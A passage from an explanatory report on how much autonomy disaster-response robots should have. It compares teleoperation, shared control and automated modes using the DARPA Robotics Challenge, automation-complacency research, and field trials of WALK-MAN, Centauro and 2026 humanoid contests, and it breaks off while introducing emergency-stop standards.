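On the second day, WPI-CMU's robot was standing in front of the stairs, where teams were supposed to have a full connection, when DARPA's link went down for at least six minutes. The clock kept running. The robot climbed the stairs after the connection returned, and the wait did no harm apart from the lost time. Without the delay, WPI-CMU would have finished in about 50 minutes, slightly faster than MIT with the same score, and would probably have ranked one place higher.

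As Atkeson and colleagues understood it, Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, lost its connection during several tasks the same day, including the drive, and crashed the car. They were from a rival team, so the details may be wrong. They say CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself, or even driven the whole course.

The outcomes differed largely because of what each robot was doing. A standing robot with working balance software can wait in place, but a moving car needs a person or an automatic system to stop it. More automation wouldn't necessarily have helped. WPI-CMU's speed control kept the car at the chosen speed, so unless the team had set a time limit on that command, a lost link could have left the car driving with nobody steering.

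Atkeson and colleagues admit that they could easily have programmed their robot to act if the link failed unexpectedly. They had prepared for the poor connection that DARPA said would occur indoors. Contests with published rules commonly have this weakness, because teams learn to cope with the difficulties the rules describe, while the link at a disaster site may fail at any point.

### Was there too much teleoperation?

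Some observers thought the Finals mainly showed how much help robots needed. Atkeson and colleagues cite an article titled "The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a bust" and commentators who had expected much more autonomy. The Japanese press partly blamed a lack of autonomy for the disappointing results of Japan's teams.

The critics had a point, judging by DARPA's own aims. Before the contest, DARPA had hoped for robots about as competent as a two-year-old, that could obey an order such as "Close the valve". It also wanted people with little or no robotics training to be able to operate them. At the Finals, operators usually had to point out the valve to the robot first. They had practised for months, often with software they had written themselves, and still made errors.

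The robots' autonomy was also narrower than it looked. Teams knew the type of valve, the model of car and the kind of door handle in advance, and most had only one plan for each task. Some also modified the car. WPI-CMU added a step, an accelerator extension and wooden blocks to hold the robot in the seat, and IHMC and MIT each fitted a handle for the robot to hold while driving. Small changes still caused trouble. For example, KAIST reported problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

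The surprise task gives a rough idea of how teams performed with less preparation. They learned only the day before each run whether the robot would have to push a lever down or move a plug from one socket to another. The lever took 5 minutes 36 seconds on average and the plug 11 minutes 25 seconds. Serious incidents other than falls and resets occurred in 14 per cent of attempts at the lever and 30 per cent at the plug. A dropped plug hung near the robot's knees, and the researchers saw no team try to pick it up again.

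The critics were less convincing if they meant that operators held the robots back, because a person usually had to work out what to do next when the task was unfamiliar or a foot landed badly. Removing the operators would have prevented some of their errors, but it would also have removed the main way to recover from the robots' errors. Atkeson and colleagues still partly agree with the critics. They think teams relied too much on operators and the constant slow link because many teams had more experts in hardware and control than in perception.

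They mainly recommended improving how people controlled the robots. They wanted interfaces that prevented mistakes, let operators undo them and showed less information. They suggested that the ideal might be a large green start button and a much larger red stop button. This would suit a familiar task, but operators also wanted to control the robot at many levels, down to single joints. An interface probably needs both, with the detailed controls hidden until the operator asks for them.

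Some useful forms of autonomy would have left the operator in charge. Software could check that the hand is holding the valve before turning the wrist, or block a change in the robot's state if the operator has skipped a step. Such checks address errors seen at the Finals and are much easier to build than a robot that needs only the instruction "close valve 204."

The contest could not show how much autonomy would have been best. To find out, researchers would need to have the same operators run the same robot at several levels of autonomy, in random order. Boston Engineering also recommends varying the course, for example by giving teams a list of possible valves and doors without telling them which they will meet or where. A test for disaster work should include complete communications blackouts to show what the robot does without help or interference from its operator.

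## Does more autonomy make a remote robot safer?

More autonomy usually makes a remote robot's work faster and easier while the automation works, but it can make the robot harder to rescue when the automation fails. Software doesn't get tired, and software running on the robot can react without waiting for delayed video. However, an operator with little to do may stop paying attention, fall out of practice and notice a fault too late. The effect on safety depends on which function the software takes over and how often it will fail where the robot is going.

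The DARPA contest couldn't separate these effects, because each team had its own robot, software and operators. Experiments on simpler robots have come closer.

### What manual control costs

In *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022) describe how hard it is to control a robot's every movement by hand. They trained as robot operators in a five-day exercise at KHG, the German nuclear industry's accident-response organisation, whose robots had no autonomous functions.

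In the main mission, the operator drove Telemax, a robot with wheels, flippers and an arm, to a mock-up of a room in a nuclear plant. The operator had to hook the door handle with a wire loop and reverse the robot while moving the arm, so the door could swing open. Inside, they had to take the lid off a shielded container, pick up an object the size of an AA battery, put it in the container and then do everything in reverse to get out. A second robot, with its own operator, followed Telemax to give an outside view.

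Three trainees carried out the mission in about 65 minutes on average, and two needed help. A team member acting as safety spotter near the robot had to talk the operator through getting the robot out. In a real accident, nobody could have stood there. The trainees made more unnecessary movements as they tired. The team concluded that the operator's attention was the main limit, because one person had to interpret narrow, flickering camera views while steering both a vehicle and an arm.

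The exercise shows how much room there is for improvement, but three trainees and some informal notes are not much evidence. Nobody tried automation, so the exercise can't show that it would have done better.

Delay causes a different kind of error. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (Pappas, Chiou and colleagues, 2020), three expert operators drove a simulated wheeled robot through a disaster site. Each made four runs by direct teleoperation and four with shared control. The researchers delayed commands by one second, cut the video to 2.5 frames a second and added obstacles that weren't on the map.

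Pappas and colleagues based their shared control on VFH+, an obstacle-avoidance method. The software maps nearby obstacles with a laser, enlarges them to allow for the robot's width and finds openings between them. It normally picks the opening that best leads to a destination. The researchers removed the destination, so the software was biased toward going straight ahead. They then averaged its command with the operator's, giving each equal weight.

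Compared with direct teleoperation, shared control cut the average run from 205.1 to 158.3 seconds and collisions from 2.8 to 0.25 per run, a drop of about 91 per cent (the paper gives 120 per cent, which is impossible). Under direct teleoperation, operators often gave a command, saw no effect and added another, so the robot swung from side to side even in straight corridors. Under shared control, the software corrected the robot's course, so operators only had to indicate a general direction.

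The improvement is large, but it comes from three people in one simulated building. The statistical tests also treated each person's repeated runs as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

An older approach, *safeguarded teleoperation*, is a form of guarded motion that blocks only the commands that would cause a collision. Researchers built a version for lunar rovers in the 1990s to cope with delay. Pappas and colleagues consider such interventions intrusive, and they cite a robotic wheelchair whose safeguard kept it from getting through a narrow doorway without a separate control mode. Their own system had a similar problem in narrow corridors, so they set the robot's radius in the software to 40 centimetres instead of 53, then added 10 per cent for safety.

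An outright stop is easier to oversee than blended control, though, because the operator can tell that the software has intervened. A robot that drifts left under blended control may be avoiding a hole or may have a faulty wheel, and the two can look the same on a slow video.

### When two drivers share one robot

Chiou and colleagues' experiments on switching control come closer to the comparison that the DARPA contest lacked, because the same people controlled the same wheeled robot in several ways. The switching software chose between manual driving and the robot's own navigation by calculating how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. If the robot's actual speed fell short for long enough, the software switched to the other mode.

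In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one area, the researchers disturbed the robot's laser to disrupt its navigation. In another, they distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated objects. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search offices on one floor of a university building. They looked for hazard signs and for stuffed toys that represented living or dead victims, and had to sketch what they found on a floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

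The table gives the averages for these experiments and for the shared-control study. Workload is the operators' own rating, and lower means easier.

| Test | Who controlled the robot | Time | Collisions per run | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze, 16 people | Operator switched modes | 418.5 s | 0.63 | 43.6 |
| | Software switched modes | 392.3 s | 0.81 | 28.9 |
| | Either could switch | 374.2 s | 0.38 | 33.2 |
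| Real building, 12 people | Operator drove throughout | 366.3 s | 0.25 | 38.9 |
| | Operator switched modes | 327.9 s | 0.08 | 25.9 |
| | Either could switch | 349.5 s | 0.08 | 29.9 |
| Simulated site, 3 people | Operator drove throughout | 205.1 s | 2.8 | Not reported |
| | Shared control | 158.3 s | 0.25 | Not reported |

In the maze, people finished fastest when either the operator or the software could switch modes. But the times for operator-only switching came from the same people seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. In the real building, where the researchers varied the order of the conditions, this advantage disappeared. Operators were clearly faster when only they could switch modes than when they had to drive throughout. Their times when the software could also switch did not differ significantly from those in either of the other conditions.

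Chiou and colleagues blame the conflict for control between operator and software. The software treated an operator who moved closer to read a hazard sign as one who was failing to reach the goal. It took over, the operator took control back, and this could happen again a few seconds later. The mode changed about 15 times per run when both could switch it, compared with nine times when only the operator could. The software made three or four of the 15 switches. Its only rule for recognising such situations was not to interfere while the robot was reversing, so it had no rule for an operator who had stopped to look at something.

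The collision figures are weak evidence about safety. Collision counts did not differ significantly between conditions in either experiment, and in the real building there were three collisions in 12 runs with direct teleoperation and one in 12 runs with each of the other conditions. Switching saved time and effort, which could prevent accidents on a longer mission, but these tests were too short and too easy to show that.

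The runs also lasted only six or seven minutes, hardly long enough for anyone to become complacent, though one participant in the maze remarked that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". With help from the software, people solved the puzzles about as fast as when they weren't driving. This is good for productivity, but it can also teach operators to stop checking on the robot.

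All of these robots had wheels or tracks, so the results don't transfer directly to humanoids. Because a humanoid has many more joints to control, its operator may gain even more from automation. But a humanoid may fall if control switches between the operator and the software halfway through a step, while a wheeled robot can stay still until it is clear which one has control.

### What happens to an operator who only watches?

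In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, where computers did the routine work and people stood by for emergencies. She pointed out that a designer may automate a job because people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hardest parts of the job.

Bainbridge described several ways in which watching makes a person worse at taking over. Manual skill fades without use. Much like the drivers struggling with a one-second delay, an operator who is out of practice overcorrects and makes the process swing back and forth, where an experienced one would make a few well-timed adjustments. The operator also lacks a sense of what has been happening. She noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process,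 but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

Watching is itself difficult. Citing research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Later researchers used the term *complacency* for the resulting habit of relying too much on automation that has worked well and checking it too little. An operator with other work to do has a good reason to look elsewhere if a robot has placed its hand correctly 500 times, so complacency isn't necessarily laziness.

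Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A humanoid with a weakening knee motor could stand normally for some time while its balance software shifted the load to other joints. The operator would see nothing wrong until the software could no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor for unusual changes even while they were still meeting their control targets.

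Such an operator loses *situation awareness*, the usual term for noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested this loss with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, helped people make decisions and then failed. People with poor awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. The most likely explanation was that they had gone from working out the problem to passively receiving an answer.

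An operator may also understand the situation but be wrong about which mode the machine is in, a mistake called *mode confusion*. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. With a humanoid, the same push on a joystick might move an arm in one mode and start the robot walking in another.

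Automated driving gives some idea of how long it can take to resume control. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers need about 15 seconds to take over a highly automated car and up to 40 to steady it completely. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that partial automation left drivers with a poorly matched workload in some studies, while in others their workload was about the same as in manual driving.

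### How strong is the trade-off?

Experiments on automation often disagree, partly because they are small. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one function, or if it also took on a later function, such as choosing an action after analysing information.

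The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how well that ranking matched people's performance, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. While the automation worked, tau averaged 0.51, which means that people performed better with the more automated system in about three out of four comparisons, ignoring ties. After it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, and they did better with the less automated system in about two out of three. More automation also went with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Workload tended to fall (−0.24), but this result was not statistically significant.

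The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. That suggests it is sensible to automate the analysis but leave the selection of actions to a person, at least when designers expect a person to take over. But these figures are based on rankings, which don't measure the size of a difference, so they can't be used to estimate the number of extra accidents.

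To estimate that, a buyer would need to know how often the automation fails and how often the operator catches it. Roughly,

accident rate = p × m

where p is the share of missions in which the automation fails and m is the share of those failures that the operator misses. Suppose that manual control leads to an accident in 4 missions out of 100. An automated robot fails in 5 out of 100, and its inattentive operator misses 40 per cent of the failures, so there are 2 accidents. The automated robot is twice as safe, even with a complacent operator. Now send the same robot and the same operator into a wrecked building, where the automation fails in 20 missions out of 100. There are 8 accidents, twice as many as under manual control (if manual control stays as safe there, which is generous).

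The numbers are invented, and Jamieson and Skraaning would probably distrust any such prediction. They regard complex systems as essentially unpredictable and would rather learn by observing them. Still, the example shows why a robot's good record in an orderly test hall may not predict its performance in a disaster, and why m matters less as p gets smaller.

### Balance, task and goal

Autonomy can mean that a humanoid's software keeps the robot upright, carries out a task such as turning a valve, or chooses which valve to turn. The overseer has different things to watch and stop in each case.

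| What the software does | What an overseer can see | What an overseer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its balance | A shrinking margin or an alarm, usually too late to correct by hand | The movement that is upsetting the robot, but not the balancing |
| Carries out a task | The plan in advance, then the hand and the object | The arm or the next step |
| Chooses the goal | The choice and the reasons, if the robot displays them | The choice before the robot acts; afterwards, only what remains of the action |

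The case for automating balance is very strong. According to the capture-point formula, an uncorrected balance error grows to several times its size within half a second, so an operator who needs 15 seconds to take over can't help. Complacency matters little here, because operators never had a useful manual skill to lose. An overseer can still protect the robot's balance indirectly, for instance by rejecting a route over loose rubble.

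Automating a task has benefits and drawbacks closer to those in the experiments. The robot moves faster and more smoothly, but the operator loses some practice and awareness. The operator can regain some of that awareness if the robot previews its plan and pauses before it grips the valve. The preview and the pause each give the operator a chance to notice a mistake, and stopping the arm then usually leaves the robot standing.

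The robot's choice of goal is the hardest decision to oversee because the robot may carry out a bad choice perfectly. If it closes the wrong valve, every joint reaches its target, no alarm sounds and the video looks normal. Someone can catch the error only if they know which valve the robot should have chosen. They need to see the proposed choice before the robot acts, along with the valve's label and preferably the alternatives.

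*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment that divided work between pilots and a computer. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation. The paper concludes that there are performance reasons, apart from moral ones, for leaving the decision with the pilot. But a faster response doesn't prove that a pilot would catch a wrongly identified target, and a pilot who relies on the computer to find targets may approve whatever it finds.

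### Can one person look after four robots?

Organisations often want more autonomy so that one person can run several robots. A common estimate of how many robots one person can run uses *neglect time*, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

robots per operator = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

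If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one operator can handle at most 1 + 60 ÷ 20 = 4 robots. Each robot needs help for 20 seconds out of every 80, so four robots fill the operator's time.

The calculation holds only if the robots need help at different times. If two have a fault at the same moment, one gets no attention for at least 20 seconds. This would happen often. If each robot needs help a quarter of the time, at random and independently of the others, the chance that two or more need help at any given moment is 26 per cent with four robots, 16 per cent with three and 6 per cent with two. In a real disaster the faults may not be independent, since an aftershock or a failed radio relay can affect every robot at once.

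The estimate also leaves out the time an operator needs to work out what a neglected robot has been doing. If that takes 15 seconds, as it may for drivers, interaction time rises to 35 seconds and the formula gives 2.7 robots, or two in practice.

More autonomy greatly raises the estimate. With a neglect time of ten minutes and the original 20 seconds of help, one operator could in theory manage 31 robots. But the operator would see each robot for only 20 seconds about every ten minutes, and would know very little about any of them when something went wrong. The formula was designed to estimate how much work a team can do, and it is dangerously optimistic when used to estimate how many emergencies one person can handle.

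KHG staffs its missions differently. On one job, it had two robots and two operators, under a head of operations who could intervene. This is expensive, but the operator controlling the arm has someone else to provide the view.

### What alarms and pauses can fix

Arguably, nobody needs to watch four robots continuously, because each robot can monitor itself, sound an alarm when it has trouble and pause until somebody is free. Two simultaneous faults would then only cause a delay.

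Stopping automatically works for many tracked robots and many faults. Bainbridge said that if an unlikely event needs quick attention, the operator must have an alarm, and even "alarms on alarms". She thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer wherever stopping is simple and little is lost by it. A small tracked robot that stops in an empty corridor fits that description.

The first problem is that an alarm has to recognise the fault, and a robot that has chosen the wrong valve doesn't detect its mistake. False alarms are also hard to avoid when faults are rare. The error detector that DRCHubo's developers tried on another robot was right 88 per cent of the time. Suppose a detector had that accuracy on both good and faulty steps, and that 10 steps in 1,000 were faulty. It would catch about 9 of the faults and raise about 119 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would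 be real. An operator would soon learn to dismiss the alarms, and with four robots would be doing so constantly.

A more specific alarm might help, because a message such as "right hand may have missed the valve" is quicker to check than a red light. It is also a higher degree of automation than a general alarm under the definitions in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, because it identifies the problem for the operator. Operators may come to rely on that too, and there is still no complete answer to Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm system itself has failed.

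The pause is a bigger problem for humanoids. Bainbridge contrasted processes that can shut down with those that somebody or something has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A standing humanoid is more like the aircraft because it has to keep balancing while it waits. It may also be holding one end of a stretcher or standing where a fire is about to spread. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and that people shouldn't build the process if nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. That seems a fair test for a humanoid that will work next to casualties.

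A robot that pauses for help also tends to do so at the worst moment for its operator. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a firefighting robot that would estimate its reliability in each situation and lower its own autonomy when it was unsure. This is better than carrying on regardless, but it hands the cases the software finds hardest to someone who may have been looking at another screen. The team therefore planned to have the robot explain each switch. In an earlier study, some of its members had found that explaining motion-planning failures improved both trust and performance. EASIER was a plan with no results yet, and more trust isn't always desirable, because operators should trust a robot about as much as its reliability justifies.

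### What an overseer needs

An operator can prevent harm only if the video delay, the time to notice and react, and the command delay add up to less than the time until the harm occurs. Suppose the link takes one second each way, and an attentive operator needs two seconds to notice a problem and two more to react. In those six seconds, a robot hand moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 60 centimetres, while one moving at 2 centimetres a second travels 12. Slowing the hand near a person may improve oversight more than a better screen would, though the job takes longer.

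During a task, the operator also needs to see the robot's hand and the object, from more than one angle if possible, which is why KHG sends a second robot. When choosing a goal, the operator needs to see the proposed goal and the evidence for it. Displays should clearly show which mode the robot is in and whether the software has just changed a command.

Letting only the operator restart a stopped robot, as WPI-CMU did, would help avoid the kind of conflict seen in the university building. The drawback is that the operator can be wrong or out of contact, but the robot won't resume a movement on its own while someone is leaning in to free its hand.

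Organisations will probably find practice the easiest condition to neglect. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator time if that seemed unrealistic. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Disaster robots aren't used in regular shifts, and their operators may go months without a real mission. KHG keeps a team on call around the clock and trains about 140 other people from service companies. A humanoid that handled most jobs by itself would not necessarily reduce the need for training, because its operators would get less practice from ordinary missions and would still have to handle the situations the robot couldn't.

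## How have humanoids fared in rescue trials, and who controls today's models?

Robots with human-like upper bodies have opened doors, turned valves and measured earthquake damage in realistic trials, but they worked slowly and people directed most of what they did. The trials of two European research robots, WALK-MAN and Centauro, are documented in fair detail. One robot moved on wheels and the other on four legs, and neither was responding to an emergency. Reports on 2026 models contain much less detail about who controls what.

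### A damaged house in Amatrice

On 24 August 2016 a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck central Italy and destroyed the town centre of Amatrice. After such a disaster, rescuers first look for survivors, and then engineers and architects spend weeks or months entering damaged buildings to judge which are still sound. They have to start again after every aftershock. In 1997 an aftershock brought down part of the basilica in Assisi during an inspection and killed four people.

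*WALK-MAN Humanoid Robot*, by Negrello, Settimi and colleagues, describes a field test of a robot for this second phase. The team considered the first phase unrealistic because rescue leaves little time and robots weren't reliable enough. The test was a planned exercise in a real four-room house. The team visited the area a month beforehand and chose in advance which object the robot would fetch and which door it would open. They also put WALK-MAN's upper body on a four-wheeled base because they didn't trust legs on uneven ground.

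The pilot sat outside, wearing a virtual-reality headset and two sensor armbands on each arm. The robot's head turned with the pilot's. The armbands measured arm position and muscle activity, so the robot's hand closed when the pilot's did. This was direct teleoperation, with software that kept the robot from hitting itself. The equipment cost about €5,400, including two laptops, and a new pilot needed a minute or two to calibrate the hand control.

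WALK-MAN pushed one door open, opened another by its handle, collected several objects and scanned the rooms with a laser. Experts near the pilot used the scans to check that the walls were upright and to measure cracks. The crack widths were within 6 millimetres of hand measurements. That was accurate enough for the official form, which has categories for light, medium to severe, and very heavy damage, but not to show whether an aftershock had widened a crack by a millimetre.

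Eight people from the civil defence, the Red Cross and the town judged the robot useful for a first assessment. Fetching objects was possible but not easy, and fixing sensors to a wall was difficult because the pilot couldn't feel the contact.

Only three people tried the controls, two of them experienced robot pilots, and Negrello and colleagues report no success rates or task times. The test therefore shows that an engineer can assess a house remotely using a robot, but not how often this would work or whether it would be faster than walking in. The ground floor was also fairly easy to cross. Inspectors skip buildings that have visibly begun to collapse, so most of the floors they cross are fairly clear. A wheeled robot can manage the ground floor in these conditions, but stairs or large debris would have stopped this one.

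### Centauro's choice of controls

Centauro has a humanlike upper body and four legs that end in wheels. It weighs 92 kilograms, and its battery lasts about two hours. Its developers tested it twice at KHG, the German nuclear accident-response organisation, which told them what its operators found hardest. KHG usually replaces an operator after about 15 minutes because concentrating on camera images is tiring.

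The developers doubted that one set of controls would suit every task, so they built several. The main operator wore a telepresence suit with a headset and a frame around the arms and hands that passed forces back from the robot. Support operators had a joystick for driving and a *six-axis mouse*, a knob that moves the robot's hand in any direction or rotates it. They could restrict the hand to a single axis, for example to push a plug straight into a socket. They could also trigger single steps, play stored motions, or give the robot a destination or an object to grasp.

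*Remote Mobile Manipulation with the Centauro Robot* covers the first round of tests in the most detail. Its results are unusually helpful because operators tried some tasks with both the suit and the mouse.

 The figures in *Remote Mobile Manipulation with the Centauro Robot* (2019) for those tasks are:

| Task | Suit | Six-axis mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep a surface with a dummy radiation sensor | 1 of 1, 30 s | 2 of 2, 32 s |
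| Insert an electrical plug | 1 of 5, 300 s | 3 of 3, 151 s |
| Drive a screw into wood | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3, 613 s |

The times are averages for successful attempts. The operators had experience with the controls but had not practised the tasks, and they couldn't see the robot directly.

The suit was quick when a task needed strength or a sweeping movement. Operators opened a small door in 42 seconds and turned a wheel-shaped valve in 80, and they succeeded in all three attempts at each. They could feel when the valve reached its limit. But they struggled to align small parts, because every slight movement of their own hands moved the robot's. They disconnected a fire hose in all three attempts but failed all three times to reconnect it.

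The mouse made small corrections easy, but it gave the operators no sense of force. On the third attempt with the plug, they pushed too hard and broke a plastic part in the robot's wrist. *Supervised Autonomous Locomotion and Manipulation for Disaster Response with a Centaur-like Robot* (Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) reports two successes in three attempts, while the later paper reports three. With so few attempts, counting that one as a failure lowers the success rate from 100 to 67 per cent.

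Some failures had little to do with the controls. Operators in the suit cut a wire in only three of nine attempts, mainly because the cutting tool had a small trigger. The last three attempts succeeded after the team enlarged it. On the stairs, the robot's leg motors overheated and it had to stop halfway up.

Crossing a field of uneven blocks took almost 15 minutes, and towards the end the operator began to choose the wrong foot or movement. To catch these mistakes, the operators announced each action aloud and waited for a colleague to approve it. This slowed them down, but both crossings succeeded.

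An operator could switch from the suit to the mouse at any point in a task, because mouse control starts from wherever the robot's hand is. Switching back was much harder, because the suit ties the position of the robot's hand to that of the operator's. MIT's SUPERMAN had the same problem in the 1970s.

### The final test at KHG

Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow*, report a harder round of tests at the end of the project. The operators sat in a separate room, and a neutral referee rated each task and prevented anyone near the robot from communicating with them. They had not trained for the tasks. The team could make up to three runs and count the best, though it says that most tasks succeeded on the first. These are some of the results:

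| Task | Main controls | Rating | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross uneven blocks with loose wood on top | Single steps, joystick and manual corrections | 100% | 87:38 |
| Climb three steps | Stored motions and joystick | 100% | 10:02 |
| Cross a 50 cm gap | Stored motions and joystick | 100% | 3:26 |
| Unlock a door and pass through | Mouse and joystick | 100% | 13:30 |
| Connect and disconnect a fire hose | Mouse | 100% | 10:10 |
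| Fix a shackle to a wall | Mouse | 100% | 24:35 |
| Climb onto a platform and turn a wheel-shaped valve | Single steps, joystick and suit | 60% | 23:30 |
| Drive round debris and climb two steps | Autonomous planner | 75% | 2:50 |
| Grasp and operate an unfamiliar drill | Autonomous grasping | 75% | 0:46 |

The operators could do most of what KHG asked, but often too slowly for an emergency. The crossing with loose wood used up nearly three-quarters of the battery's expected life. At 15 minutes per operator, that one obstacle would have taken about six shifts. The camera showing the rear feet also lost its connection during the crossing, so the operators used a sensor on the robot's right arm instead.

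Part of the suit broke while the robot was turning a lever-shaped valve. The operators switched to the mouse to finish the job, then did all the remaining tasks without the suit. The spare controls were useful, but because of the breakdown, the final test provides little evidence about the suit. In a later, separate test, an operator in the suit picked up a glue gun with one hand, passed it to the other and adjusted the grip in 88 seconds.

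The low score for the wheel-shaped valve came from a misunderstanding. The operators turned it one full circle each way and thought they had finished, but the referee expected them to open and close it completely. More autonomy wouldn't have prevented this, because a robot given the same instruction could have stopped at the same point. Measuring the flow through the pipe might have prevented the mistake.

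The two autonomous tasks were fast, but neither fully succeeded. After about 30 seconds of mapping and planning, Centauro drove round the debris and began to climb. It lost its balance when it lifted a rear foot onto the steps. The planner used an old model of the robot that left out recent changes, including the battery, so it miscalculated the centre of mass. In an earlier laboratory test, autonomous climbing had worked in all three attempts.

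A preview based on the same outdated model would have shown a stable robot, so an operator who checked the plan could easily have approved it. Previews were associated with better results in the DARPA contest, but they can only catch errors that the model can represent. Reweighing the robot after changing its hardware would have been a better safeguard in this case.

Autonomous grasping succeeded in 7 of 14 attempts in the first round. In the final test, the robot found the drill and gripped it with both hands, but its right hand was slightly out of place and couldn't work the trigger. After putting the drill down, the robot knocked it over.

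Klamt and colleagues conclude that neither pure teleoperation nor pure autonomy suits such a robot. Their results fit this view, though they didn't test it by having the same operators do each task in every mode. They also say more autonomous controls were generally faster relative to the task's difficulty. That seems right, but the added speed is less useful if it leads to a fall on the stairs.

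One of their tools, a *digital twin*, combines the two approaches. It is a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings. At the gap, the operators froze the real robot, Centauro, and tried several ways across with the twin. Centauro could wait because it stood on four legs. The operators could then have it carry out the method that worked. The time in the table does not include this rehearsal.

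### Three finishers in Beijing

The World Humanoid Robot Games held their firefighting final on 16 August 2026 at a fire brigade in Beijing. According to Global Times (2026), 23 teams entered. Each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves of different types, and find a fire extinguisher and put out a fire. The organisers placed the substances and chose the valves at random, so teams could not prepare as precisely as at the DARPA Finals, where they knew the type of valve in advance.

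Twelve teams competed that Sunday, and three finished. It rained, and the changing light made it harder for robots to recognise objects. Chinese company UniX AI's robot finished within the time limit but was slow by a firefighter's standards and needed two tries to line up the extinguisher. The Tiangong team's robot completed only one of the three tasks. Some of the robots had wheels instead of feet, so the result doesn't measure how well humanoids walk at a fire.

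The rules allowed remote control, so "three of twelve" is not a success rate for autonomous robots. Daily News' *China Focus Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), a report from the news agency Xinhua, explains that the scenario events, which included firefighting, multiplied a fully autonomous robot's score by 1 and a remote-controlled robot's by 0.5. Most events the year before had allowed either method, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Official Registration Now Open for 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games*. Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced that the new rules would encourage full autonomy.

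If each of the three tasks was worth one point, a team that completed all of them by remote control would get 1.5 points, while a team whose robot completed two by itself would get 2. Under this rule, a team scores higher with autonomy whenever its robot can do more than half as much alone as it can with an operator. That is a reasonable way to encourage research, but a fire chief would choose the robot that completed all three tasks.

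Global Times doesn't say how the three finishers were controlled. Its reporter saw team members in virtual-reality headsets adjusting robots shortly before their runs, but that doesn't establish who controlled the robots during the runs. UniX AI had programmed its robot to try the extinguisher up to three times and to stop trying once it detected white smoke, so at least that step seems to have been autonomous, although a person could have directed the rest.

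The smoke rule was also a narrow test of success. If the white smoke came from the extinguisher, it showed that the robot had sprayed something but didn't show that the fire was out. Human firefighters at the contest watched to see whether the robots used the extinguisher correctly.

The result is some evidence about reliability, because nine teams failed to finish even though the rules let them use an operator for half the points. Some may have risked using autonomy for the higher score, and others may have had trouble that no operator could fix. According to Daily News, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot manufacturer Unitree, said that robots can succeed nearly every time in controlled settings but do much worse when the object or the surroundings change. Rain is one such change.

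### What Minerva says about Roger

Minerva Humanoids, which develops robots for dangerous jobs, says that its humanoid, Roger, handles balance, recovery from falls and navigation, while a remote specialist does the skilled work. *Sandor Felber*, the RAISE Summit conference's biography of the chief executive, calls the company's robots "teleoperated" and mentions uses from public safety to refineries.

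The Japanese cockpit divided the work in a similar way two decades ago. That division still makes sense because a refinery technician is probably better than the robot at assessing a leaking flange.

Automatic recovery from falls would improve on the DARPA Finals, where no two-legged robot got up again by itself. It could save someone from going in to fetch the robot. But it would also create a new risk for helpers, because the robot might get up while someone was leaning over it. It would be safer if the robot got up only on the operator's order, at least while the link worked. Without a link, the robot would need some way to check that nobody was close.

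"Navigation" also needs a more precise definition. It might mean avoiding obstacles on the way to a point the operator has marked, or choosing a route through an unfamiliar plant. In the second case, the robot could decide to cross a wet floor or pass close to a casualty.

MBZUAI, an artificial-intelligence university in Abu Dhabi, describes a partnership with a humanoid maker named Minerva, which may be the same company. It says the robots should work at levels from teleoperation to "fully independent execution". If this is the same Minerva, the two descriptions needn't conflict, since one may refer to the product and the other to the research, but a buyer should still ask which functions work today.

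All of these claims come from the company or a partner. A test like KHG's, with operators in another room, a referee and unfamiliar tasks, would be a good way to check them. It should also record how often the operator has to take over walking, and what Roger does if the link fails while the robot is holding something.

### What does an emergency stop assume?

Rules for stopping machines mostly assume that a machine without power is harmless. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which would affect a standing humanoid differently:

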